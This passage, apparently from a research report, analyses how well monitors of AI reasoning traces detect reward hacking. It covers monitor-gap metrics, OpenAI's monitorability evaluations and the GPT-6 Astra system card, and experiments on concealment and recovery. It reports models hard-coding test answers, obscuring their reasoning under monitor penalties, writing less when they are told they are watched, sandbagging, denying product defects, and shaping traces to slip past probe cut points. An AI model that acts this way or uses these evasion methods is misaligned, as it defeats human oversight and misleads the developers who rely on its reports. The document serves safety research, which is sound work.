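Training on outputs affects an action-only monitor most, because it changes the text that this monitor reads. Suppose a full-transcript monitor catches 95% of hacks and an action-only monitor catches 60%. The developer then penalises suspicious-looking outputs, and the model learns to make its hacks look more ordinary. If recall falls to 70% and 30% respectively, the gap grows from 35 points to 40. Anyone tracking only the gap would miss the problem, even though the full-transcript monitor now misses six times as many hacks.

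Training for shorter reasoning should affect the action-only score less, provided that the model still takes the same actions. But the length limit may also apply to the answer, and a shorter answer may omit an explanation that an action-only monitor would have used. The model may also become less consistent, as it did in the diabetes test, and so attempt different hacks. If neither happens, losing evidence from the trace narrows the gap, and losing the whole trace closes it.

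It is harder to predict how reinforcement learning on new tasks would affect the gap, because the training changes the model's abilities and the hacks it finds as well as its traces. The hint tests can't resolve this because an answer of "B" looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied it from the prompt, so an action-only monitor has little evidence before or after training. The gains that Xiong and colleagues measured would probably widen the gap on those questions, but those gains don't show what would happen with hacks that are visible in code.

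Wang and colleagues report a drop in action-only scores for looped models, but they describe the action-only monitor as seeing both the trace and the action. If that description is accurate, the drop is weak evidence about monitors that see only actions. Measuring the effect on such a monitor would require running it with the trace removed.

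## Standard evaluations and developers' reports on frontier models

Most of the training experiments used models with a few billion parameters. To find out whether frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, developers need tests they can run the same way on each new model. OpenAI has published results from such tests since December 2025. Its report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes a substantial decline in how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning.

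### A score that doesn't depend on the rate of misbehaviour

The usual score in these evaluations is g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. It multiplies the true positive rate (recall) by the true negative rate, which is the share of innocent runs that the monitor leaves unflagged:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

In the earlier batch of 1,000 invented runs, the full-transcript monitor had 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, so its score is 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78. The action-only monitor had 50% recall and the same false-positive rate, so its score is 0.49.

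If hacks became less common but a monitor's true positive and true negative rates stayed the same, its g-mean² would not change, whereas its precision and accuracy would. This makes g-mean² suitable for comparing checkpoints that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

The g-mean² score has weaknesses. A monitor with 90% recall and a 40% false-positive rate scores 0.54, and so does one with 55% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, though a developer would use them very differently. Flagging half of all runs at random scores 0.25. A difference in g-mean² between two monitors can come from false alarms as well as missed hacks, so it doesn't exactly measure the monitor gap.

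### Why a hint's influence can only be bounded

Many evaluations test whether something in the prompt changed the model's answer. Evaluators ask the model the same question many times with a hint and many times without it. Suppose the model answers B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 runs with it. The hint clearly affects how often the model answers B, but for any one of those 50 runs, nobody knows what the model would have answered without the hint, so evaluators can't label whether the hint caused that answer.

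The two sets of runs do give a minimum. If the model would have answered B in about 20 runs anyway, the hint must have caused at least 30 of the 50. It caused more than 30 if it also put the model off B in some runs. The minimum share is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the hinted answer with and without the hint. Here R is 0.6. The intervention version of g-mean², which Lewis-Lim and colleagues used in their study of shorter reasoning, divides the observed recall by R and caps the result at 1. It then multiplies by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs with the hint that gave some other answer and one for runs without the hint:

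g-mean² = min(1, TPR / R) × √(TNR with hint × TNR without hint)

If the monitor flags 24 of the 50 runs, its observed recall is 48% and its adjusted recall is 0.48/0.6, or 80%. The adjustment favors the monitor because it assumes that all 24 flags were on runs where the hint made the difference.

*Learning to Be Monitored* proves that the adjusted figure is an upper bound on causal recall, the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. The paper also derives a lower bound from the opposite assumption. Up to 20 of the 24 flags could have fallen on runs in which the model would have answered B anyway, which leaves 4 of 30, or 13%. In general,

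(TPR + R − 1) / R ≤ causal recall ≤ TPR / R

with both ends kept between 0 and 1. Running the model more often would not narrow the range from 13% to 80%, because the uncertainty comes from never seeing the same run with and without the hint. A hint towards an answer that the model almost never gives would narrow it a great deal. If the model answered B in only 2% of runs without the hint, the same 24 flags would put causal recall between 46% and 50%.

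The bounds matter most when training changes how much the model relies on the hint. If observed recall stays at 50% while R falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the upper bound rises from 56% to 83% and the lower bound falls from 44% to 17%. Something like this may have happened when *Learning to Be Monitored* trained Qwen3.5-4B to describe the role of hints in its traces. On logic questions, one training method looked like an improvement on the score based on the upper bound, which rose by 12.45 points, but the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22.

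### OpenAI's evaluation suite

The suite that OpenAI announced in December 2025 has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's prompt or environment, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
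- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict something that the evaluators can measure separately, such as whether a coding agent hacked its tests.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". One exception was the very low scores on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about sycophancy shows up in the trace.

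OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI treats this as only two data points and does not rule out that much larger runs could reduce monitorability. Average monitorability across many tasks can also stay level while it falls on tasks the model has learned to do with little reasoning.

Another experiment suggests how a decline could occur without any pressure on the trace. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, gave them all the same reinforcement learning data, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. A developer who moves to a larger model and lets it think less should therefore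 expect its reasoning to be somewhat harder to monitor. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI trained each size only once and the medium-sized model's results were noticeably out of line with the others.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). They reported that OpenAI had added results from the full suite to the system cards (safety reports published with its models) for o3, GPT-5 thinking, GPT-5.2 thinking and GPT-5.4 thinking. OpenAI also committed to including these results in later cards for as long as monitoring the reasoning remains an important layer of its safety strategy.

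The release also corrected a false alarm from one frontier training run. Late in the run, the intervention had almost stopped making the model sandbag, but an apparent fall in the score on a sandbagging test made it look as if the model were learning to hide its sandbagging. The original scoring rule kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to have any effect, and chance alone produces an apparent effect about half the time. Much of the score late in the run therefore came from ordinary wrong answers that the monitor had no reason to flag.

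For each problem, the new rule takes 30 runs with the intervention and 30 without it. It uses 18 runs from each set to decide whether the problem qualifies, which requires an effect larger than 1.96 standard errors, and computes the score from the other 12. Chance differences that help a problem qualify therefore don't inflate the estimate from the remaining runs. OpenAI reports no score if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, which was the case from about step 600 of the sandbagging run.

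The stricter rule can exclude interventions that have a strong effect. With 18 runs with the intervention and 18 without, one that raises the rate of an answer from 20% to 50% would qualify only about half the time. The problems that qualify can also differ from model to model, so two models' scores on the same test may be based on different questions.

### How much the tests reveal about misbehaviour

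Intervention tests mainly measure whether a model acknowledges what influenced its answer, and process tests mainly measure whether it writes out its steps. Either score could fall while monitors still caught sabotage. Process tests also lack clear negative cases. If the model gets a problem wrong, it is unclear whether it tried one of the listed solutions, and if it gets the problem right, it may have found a solution that the experts overlooked.

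Outcome-property tests come closest to testing what developers want a monitor to do, but their accuracy depends on their labels. In the Impossible Coding Tasks, the model has to write a program within a limit on length or running time that is meant to be too strict for any honest solution, so passing the tests counts as cheating. The limit is a fraction of the length or running time of a reference solution. If the reference is a readable program of 1,000 characters and the limit is 100, a model may find a correct but less readable program of 95 characters. This honest solution would be labeled as cheating, and a monitor that correctly didn't flag it would have lower measured recall.

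As a model becomes more capable, it should find more of these short solutions, so its measured monitorability would fall even if it described every real hack in full. A stricter limit creates a different problem, because a model told to solve a hard task in 20 characters may conclude that the number is a typo, explain this in its trace and relax the limit. Whether that is cheating depends on what the prompt allowed.

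OpenAI found similar problems with labels when it reviewed its own results for Astra. In Confirmation Consent, which tests whether the model gets approval before taking certain actions, most of the misses that OpenAI examined were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Sometimes they disagreed about which file operation needed approval. In other cases, the model relied on approval that the user gave later, in a message that the reasoning-only monitor was not shown.

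MonitorBench, a public benchmark from 2026, extends OpenAI's approach to a wider range of tasks and includes stress tests in which the prompt tells the model to conceal what drove its answer or to avoid a monitor. According to Wang and colleagues, who took their tasks for looped models from MonitorBench, more capable models tend to be less monitorable in its results. The score they took from it is adjusted recall, with no true negative rate, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%. This makes its figures not comparable with g-mean².

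Like the scores, the labels for what monitors see vary between studies. Wang and colleagues describe their "action-only" monitor as seeing the reasoning too, so comparing studies requires checking what each monitor received.

### Astra's scores under three views

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. It gives no action-only result, so it does not show whether the advantage of reading the trace has shrunk, because Astra's actions might also have become harder to judge.

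OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models under ordinary conditions, with no instruction to avoid detection. OpenAI ran its suite on both and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor throughout.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's average g-mean² compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller difference for long traces |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Significantly lower at most output lengths |
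| Actions and outputs only | Consistently higher |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than action-only monitors, but their advantage was smaller for Astra than for Sol. The reasoning monitors scored lower on Astra than on Sol, and the action-only monitors scored higher. Harder-to-judge actions can't explain the smaller gap, since they would have lowered the action-only score. On average, Astra's traces therefore added less to what the monitor could learn from the actions, or misled it more often.

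OpenAI's review of individual environments found several causes of the difference between Astra and Sol. The largest was that Astra writes shorter traces, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and more often leaves the trace empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, the difference largely disappeared in three environments: the Impossible Coding Tasks, a set of health questions with missing evidence, and ShadeArena, in which an agent has a covert side task.

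In two other environments, Astra's reasoning was less revealing even in long traces. One tests destructive actions. The other, Patient Opinion, adds a patient's view to a health question. The patient's view shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave a rationale that looked independent of that view. Qwen3-4B did much the same after training for shorter reasoning.

But Astra's final answers in Patient Opinion cited the patient's view more often than Sol's did, which raised the action-only monitor's score. OpenAI counts this shift of evidence from the reasoning trace to the answer as an improvement.

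Other gains in the action-only score are less informative. In ShadeArena, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them more conspicuously. OpenAI attributes Astra's higher score to this poorer concealment and sees no sign of better intentions. In the Impossible Coding Tasks, the difference came from false alarms on Sol's runs, so it would not appear in a comparison of recall. In Confirmation Consent at medium effort, the difference came mostly from two of Sol's runs that the monitor missed.

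OpenAI explains those two runs by saying that long traces confused the monitor about the order of events, but an action-only monitor should not see traces. The explanation may be loosely worded. If the monitor did receive the traces, those action-only scores can't show what the traces add.

### Equal length or equal effort

Comparing traces of equal length shows whether Astra's reasoning is less informative than the same amount of Sol's. But users choose an effort setting rather than a trace length. At medium effort, Astra's traces are much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every environment. Comparing the models at the same effort setting is the better guide to how monitoring will work in practice.

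Matching by length can also hide concealment if the model conceals by writing less. OpenAI found a sign of this in a separate test, where it instructed Astra to exploit a planted weakness. When the prompt merely mentioned that a monitor was reading the reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and the reasoning-only monitor's recall fell from 100%. A full-transcript monitor still caught every successful exploit, because the actions were plainly incriminating.

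The choice of monitor may also have favoured Sol, since a model probably follows its own style of reasoning more easily than another's. In separate tests of Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute found that it reasons in a more compressed style than Sol and uses more phrases with no clear meaning. Running a monitor from another family on the same transcripts would show how much of the decline depends on the monitor. But a different monitor could not recover anything from an empty trace, so the choice of monitor is unlikely to be the main cause.

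How well a monitor detects a behavior can depend more on what it was built to detect than on how much of the transcript it is given. In one test, OpenAI told both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. A reasoning-only monitor built to detect sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, even when the prompt told Sol to avoid detection. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring had the full transcript but caught almost none of them. Comparing only these two monitors would make it seem that adding the actions makes detection far worse.

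Outside monitors receive summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text. In the Institute's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. With so many missing, a full-transcript monitor would lose much of its advantage over an action-only monitor, even if Astra's original reasoning were clear.

### Fewer flags from a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. Part of its evidence is a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But fewer flags could mean either less misbehaviour or more missed cases.

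*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the loss of monitorability invalidates some of OpenAI's key alignment results because they depend on reading Astra's reasoning. This argument doesn't apply to tests that grade the model's actions directly, as the commentary accepts. For counts that rely on the reasoning trace, a developer would need to know how the detector's recall had changed before treating a lower count as progress.

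Some results don't depend on a monitor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. This looks like a real difference in behaviour, but Apollo regards Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as weak evidence about its alignment, because in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation.

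If Astra does misbehave less, its monitorability is also harder to measure, because there are fewer positive cases to detect. OpenAI reports an outcome-property score if a test produces at least three positive cases. With exactly three, each missed case lowers recall by about 33 percentage points.

### Competing explanations for the decline

OpenAI's main explanation is that Astra depends less on its reasoning trace. With reasoning switched off, it can do many tasks for which earlier models had to write out their steps. The AI Security Institute measured this with competition mathematics. Without written reasoning, Astra solved half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. The Institute warns that some problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate.

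Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI would prefer low figures, because a model that can shape its trace on request could also shape it to mislead a monitor. This ability grew markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and OpenAI is still investigating why. It is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure on the trace, and "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause the increase.

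*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. Based on Astra's general abilities, the commentary would have expected a figure of 5 to 9 minutes on the mathematics test. It also notes that monitorability fell most in tests of destructive actions, covert side tasks and health questions, where a model might have something to hide. This pattern is equally consistent with concealment and with less need for written reasoning. A capable model can delete a file or adopt a patient's opinion without writing much, because neither requires a long derivation.

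Training data is another possible cause. Recent text from the internet contains many discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't address them. In experiments by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, documents about monitoring made traces less revealing, but this doesn't show that such documents affected Astra.

Astra's architecture has drawn the most public attention. It uses some looping, also called recurrent depth. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* describes the amount as small and reports that OpenAI believes it has done little damage so far. Several of the safety researchers quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried mainly that it would set a precedent, and that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former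 OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

The comparison between Astra and Sol can't settle the dispute, because the two models may differ in capability, looping, time spent in reinforcement learning and exposure to text about monitoring. Each of these could lower the reasoning-only and full-transcript scores.

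### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI's confidence that it did not put direct pressure on Astra's reasoning depends on its ability to notice such pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed training in which the reward accidentally depended on the reasoning. OpenAI investigated its own case and argued that the error had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

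Part of OpenAI's evidence came from experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. Various amounts of this training did not change the measured properties of the reasoning traces. In all but one of the experiments, the grading affected more samples than in any of the accidental cases.

According to Redwood's review, the reinforcement learning involved was so extensive that even 0.015% of it would exceed the amount used in almost any published research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI left this out because the scale of its training is commercially sensitive. At that scale, a small percentage of affected samples can still amount to a lot of pressure. Most published experiments, including those that found no harm, are too small to show what that much pressure would do.

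Accidental grading of reasoning may also have affected other models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* notes that Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and suggests Anthropic's accidental training on that reasoning as a possible reason. Astra has now caught up with them, and OpenAI says this happened without significant direct pressure on its reasoning. If that is right, a high degree of control is not enough to show that a model's reasoning was graded in training.

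## Tests that separate concealment from other causes

After training has closed the monitor gap, a model that hides its reasons and a model that hacks out of habit can produce the same scores, as in the example with four outcomes. To tell them apart, a developer has to change something, such as the model's prompt, its reasoning, its training or the monitor, and see what happens.

### What hidden intent would mean

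Hidden intent is a stronger claim than obfuscation. It would mean that the model has an aim and leaves it out of the trace because it expects someone to read the trace.

Reinforcement learning can produce obfuscation without the model planning to hide anything. A penalty on the trace makes reward hacks that the trace doesn't mention more common, regardless of what happened inside the model when it produced them. Stick insects came to look like twigs in a similar way, because birds ate the ones that stood out.

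To show that a model is concealing its hacks intentionally, a developer needs evidence that it discloses them less often when it thinks it is being monitored. The developer can give the model the same tasks under two prompts, one saying that a monitor will read its reasoning and the other saying that nobody will. The comparison should include only runs that contain a hack, because the prompt may also change how often the model hacks.

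The best argument for attributing intent to a model is that it helps predict what the model will do in new situations. A model that leaves out its reasons because it expects a monitor should adapt to monitors it has never met, and disclose more when it believes nobody is watching. A model that learned to leave them out as a habit, under one monitor's penalty, would not necessarily do either. In OpenAI's test, Astra wrote much less reasoning once the prompt mentioned a monitor, and a claim of intent requires this kind of dependence.

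A model can also leave concealment out of its reasoning without being rewarded for doing so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reproduced the experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels with GPT-OSS-120B as a customer-support agent. Customers asked whether a product had a known defect. One set of documents taught the model to conceal defects, and a second described a monitor that checked its reasoning for concealment and the threat of shutdown if the monitor found any. The model then denied 55.6% of real defects, and a reasoning-only monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. The documents contained no examples of obscure reasoning, but a description of what a monitor looks for may work much like an instruction. Qwen3-32B learned to deny defects but not to obscure its reasoning, and Llama-70B didn't learn to deny them.

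The argument against the word "concealment" is that people often use it on weak evidence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) put hints in questions and found that models mentioned them in 20.7% of trials. When the prompt told the models that someone was observing their reasoning, the figure was 21.8%. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to +3.7 points, so the warning can hardly have made the models mention hints less often. The paper still calls the silence "deliberate omission", because the models confirmed seeing the hint in 99.4% of trials when asked afterwards. But a model can notice a hint without using it, and if the hint was still in the conversation, the model could confirm it just by looking back.

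A model can also leave information out of its reasoning without being told to hide it. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compared gpt-oss-20b with a model organism, a version that researchers had altered to study a problem. With no instruction to hide anything, the altered model completed side tasks without mentioning them in its reasoning, and it was harder to monitor even when its traces were as long as the original's. An instruction to hide often lowered its monitorability further, to near zero, and only this further drop depended on the instruction.

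Neither result of the two-prompt test is conclusive. Training can teach a model to stay silent when it sees the word "monitor", so the model may react to the word without planning to hide anything. A model that was penalised in every training run has had no occasion to treat unmonitored runs differently, so it may stay silent in both. We can reasonably speak of intent when disclosure changes with monitoring, but inferring it from silence alone is misleading. In a weaker sense, a model conceals its reasons if it still relies on them after training has taught it to leave them out.

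### Measuring the behaviour independently

A low monitor score doesn't show that training has stopped reward hacking, because the model may have learned to satisfy the monitor. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) measured hacking separately from the monitor score. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems. The reward depended on one visible test for each problem, and held-out tests checked whether the solution worked more generally. The easiest hack was to hard-code the answer to the visible test.

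Two of their monitors cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. If this forced answer matched the model's final code, the model had settled on its answer early, which was typical of hard-coding in this environment. One monitor cut the reasoning at five points, and the other cut it once, a quarter of the way through. Before training, their AUCs were 0.75 and 0.73, respectively. During training, an attempt lost reward if the model settled on its answer earlier than in its other attempts at the same problem.

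Zhou and Tao trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

| Monitor used in training | Median monitor score | Hacks | Passed all tests | Failed the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts, seed 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts, seed 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Five cuts, seed 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| One cut, seed 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
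| One cut, seed 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| One cut, seed 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% | 56.2% |

The median score was zero in all six cases, while the hacking rate ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. The mean score was no better at indicating how often a model hacked. With the single-cut monitor, the mean was lowest for the model that hacked most.

The models that hacked most had learned to begin with generic planning. One of them began all 128 of its final traces with a statement that it would read the tests carefully. This moved the hard-coded answer to after the points where the traces were cut, so the answers forced at those points no longer matched it.

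The penalty partly caused the zero scores, because it always favoured settling later than average and had no cutoff. With three models per monitor, the results show that both outcomes can occur, but not how often.

A third monitor, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the code, but during training it read the activations after an added question about whether the model had been truthful. Its score was almost exactly zero from the first step, and all three models trained with it hacked in at least 95% of their final attempts. Testing the probe on known hacks at the position used in training would have exposed the fault.

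Independent tests also show what models do instead of hacking. The three models that hacked least failed the visible test in 42% to 56% of attempts. Zhou and Tao read 90 of these failures and judged 88 to be genuine attempts at a general solution. In another run, which they discarded, the model collapsed and never passed the visible test, so its hacking rate was zero even though it did no useful work.

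The experiment bears on the monitor gap only by analogy, because its monitors are not an action-only monitor and a counterpart that can also read the reasoning. A gap of zero, like a median score of zero, can occur when there is very little hacking or a great deal. Independent labels can distinguish these two cases, but they can't distinguish concealment from habit.

### Testing whether the hack needs the reasoning

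A routine hack should not need written reasoning, so a developer can make the model act without a reasoning trace and see whether it still hacks. If the hacking stops, the hack depended on the trace, even if no monitor found anything incriminating in it. If the hacking continues, the hack may be a habit or simple enough for the model to plan in its activations.

It helps to repeat the test on the model from before training. If that model needed the trace to carry out the hack and the trained model doesn't, the model has learned to hack without writing out its reasoning. The developer should also check that the trained model can still do easy honest tasks without a trace, since a reasoning model may simply perform badly when forced to act at once.

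The model may need its reasoning trace for the task but not for the hack. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes four levels of necessity. The levels refer to forward passes, the runs of the network that each produce one token.

| Level | What the trace is needed for | Example with a coding hack |
|---|---|---|
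| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is easy, and the model hard-codes the expected answers. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to reason to find out that the task is too hard, then hard-codes the answers without further thought. |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor looks for | The option of hacking affects the reasoning at various points but never gets a passage of its own. |
| 3.m | At least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to that property | The model has to plan a complicated hack step by step. |

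Emmons and colleagues argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model needs it, because the trace then can't be a justification made up for an answer the model already had. Bürger and colleagues later tested this on hard classification tasks, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease. They selected cases in which Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace. They removed one fact about the patient from the prompt and measured how much less often the model reached the right diagnosis.

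The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a field in the record called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, based on the same minimum-share formula that OpenAI's intervention tests use. The traces almost never included either fact as a reason. A trace that only repeated the patient's details didn't count as disclosure.

A further experiment showed that these influences mostly passed through the reasoning. The researchers took traces that the model had written without the fact and froze both the text and the internal states behind it. They then added the fact to the prompt and made the model answer at the point where its choice had settled. This produced only about 7% of the full effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine field. The model could not wait until the end to use these facts, so this was a failure at level 2.

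A necessary trace can therefore omit an important influence even if the model was never trained to hide it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a fact may subtly bias many steps, or that the model may use it implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges to men and women. The model may also reason about the fact explicitly in its activations without writing it down. Only this last possibility resembles concealment, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

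The study used harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters. It predicts that monitoring will succeed at level 3.m if *m* is large enough, but it didn't test that level. The most informative case would be a hack that needs a long plan. If the model still needs its trace to carry out such a hack, but the trace contains no sign of the plan, disguised reasoning is a much better explanation than habit.

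### Trying to restore disclosure

If training has taught a model to leave out its reasons, further training might bring them back. Anwar and colleagues tried this with the mutual information reward from their earlier work. The reward favours traces that make the output easier to predict. This time they applied it in a separate stage after training, without a task reward, a monitor or labels for hacking. They capped the reward so that already informative traces didn't drive the training.

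One version also limits how much the model may change its output after a given trace. This makes it harder for the model to raise its score by giving existing phrases private meanings.

The researchers started with a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to hack Python problems under a monitor penalty. They chose the checkpoint with the most hacking from three training runs. The monitor sees only the reasoning.

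| | Hacking rate | Correct solutions | Recall on hacks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Recall and false alarms both rose most without the limit. A monitor that flagged a random 20.1% of runs would also catch 20.1% of the hacks. Recall exceeds the false-positive rate by about 34 points in both versions, so on this measure the monitor separates hacks from innocent runs equally well.

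The developer also benefits because there are far fewer hacks to catch. The monitor missed about 850 hacks per 1,000 runs before retraining and about 170 after retraining with the limit. If the model had still hacked in 86.3% of runs, the monitor would have missed about 540 at a recall of 37.4%.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where the model behaves as before but its trace now exposes the strategy, from replacement, where its reasoning and behaviour both change. To see which had happened, they combined one model's reasoning with the other's code on 192 held-out problems.

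| Model that wrote the reasoning | Model that wrote the code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 12.0% |
| Original | Retrained | 10.8% |
| Retrained | Original | 47.6% |
| Retrained | Retrained | 48.2% |

The source of the reasoning makes a difference of about 36 points, while the source of the code makes almost none. The original model could already write correct code when given suitable reasoning, and retraining mainly changed the model's reasoning. This is good evidence of replacement, but it doesn't show that the original traces had been hiding a plan to hack.

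A more direct version of the test would use the remaining hacks. A developer could give the original model a trace from the retrained model that openly plans a hack, then check whether the original model writes the same code it wrote after a trace that didn't mention the hack. A match would show that the stated plan leads to the hack, but not that the original model had followed that plan.

The customer-support model is a better candidate for revelation. After retraining with the limit, it denied 24.5% of real defects, down from 55.6%, and the monitor's recall on the denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. In scenarios where the model gave at least one false denial both before and after retraining, recall still rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so a change in which scenarios led to denials can't explain the improvement. Retraining without the limit eliminated the denials, so recall couldn't be measured.

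Even here, the model may have learned a new way of reporting instead of revealing reasons it had withheld. The reward can teach a model to announce a denial whether or not it had suppressed a plan.

The same retraining method also worked where nothing had rewarded hiding, so recovery is not specific to concealment. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which lowered their combined score for coverage and legibility. On science questions, retraining recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the token savings.

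Tests on harmful requests suggest that retraining does more than bring existing information into the text. The tests used either the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model or a probe on its activations to predict whether it would respond safely. Scores on the HarmBench benchmark average the accuracies on safe and unsafe responses.

| Predictor | Before retraining | After retraining |
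|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the reasoning | 60.5% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reading the reasoning | 63.8% | 74.6% |
| Probe on the activations | 71.4% | 80.2% |

Before retraining, the probe did better than both monitors, so the activations contained usable information that these monitors did not get from the text. But retraining improved the probe almost as much as it improved the monitors. If retraining had only made the model write down what its activations already contained, the probe should have gained much less, so retraining probably also made the model's behaviour more predictable.

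The restored text might also have no effect on the answer. To test this in the model with shortened reasoning, the researchers checked whether adding each stretch of the trace changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 points. The share of traces with at least one such stretch rose from 37.4% to as much as 41.9% after retraining. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence that the restored reasoning affects the answer.

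A developer could learn more from a recovery by retraining a control model whose hack is known to be a habit. If the control starts giving equally convincing reasons, the recovery is weak evidence of what the first model had been hiding.

### Asking the model afterwards

Follow-up questions are an easier way to look for missing reasons because they need no training. In work from December 2025, OpenAI kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the conversation and asked the model questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor could then read the model's new reasoning and reply.

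Asking a model a follow-up question and giving the monitor the new reasoning trace made the model easier to monitor, on average across OpenAI's tests and four of its reasoning models. The gain was largest at low reasoning effort. Asking the same question repeatedly and giving the monitor all the new traces helped further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the replies. OpenAI concludes that the models are not forthcoming with the user but reveal more in their reasoning. It calls the results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

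When a model admits to a hack, the admission is easiest to interpret if the original trace was just short. In that case, the model had a reason, left it out to save space, and gives it when asked. But a model that hacks out of habit may also explain the hack well, by seeing `exit(0)` in its code and working out what the command does, as any other reader could.

A developer can test whether a model's admission of a hack reveals its earlier reasons by giving the same transcript and question to a different model. If the second model identifies the hack equally well, the admission is not evidence of the first model's earlier reasons. If only the first model can supply a detail that later proves correct, it probably had information that was missing from the transcript.

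The developer should also ask the question about honest runs, because a question that implies wrongdoing may prompt false confessions. If a model admits to something sketchy in 90% of its hacks and 80% of its honest runs, its answers do little to distinguish the two.

Denials are harder to interpret than admissions because the model may be concealing its reasons or may have no access to what produced its action. Asking the question both with and without telling the model that someone is monitoring its reply would make the test relevant to intent.

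### Changing only the monitor

The gap may be smaller because of the monitor rather than the model. A developer can test for this by running different monitors on the same transcripts, as OpenAI did when it compared monitors on GPT-5 Thinking.

Suppose the gap was 35 points last year and is 3 points for a new model, but the developer has also upgraded both monitors. Running the new monitors on last year's transcripts gives a gap of 5 points, so the upgrade accounts for 30 of the 32 points. The new model accounts for at most 2 if the two effects add up. Running last year's monitors on the new transcripts checks that assumption.

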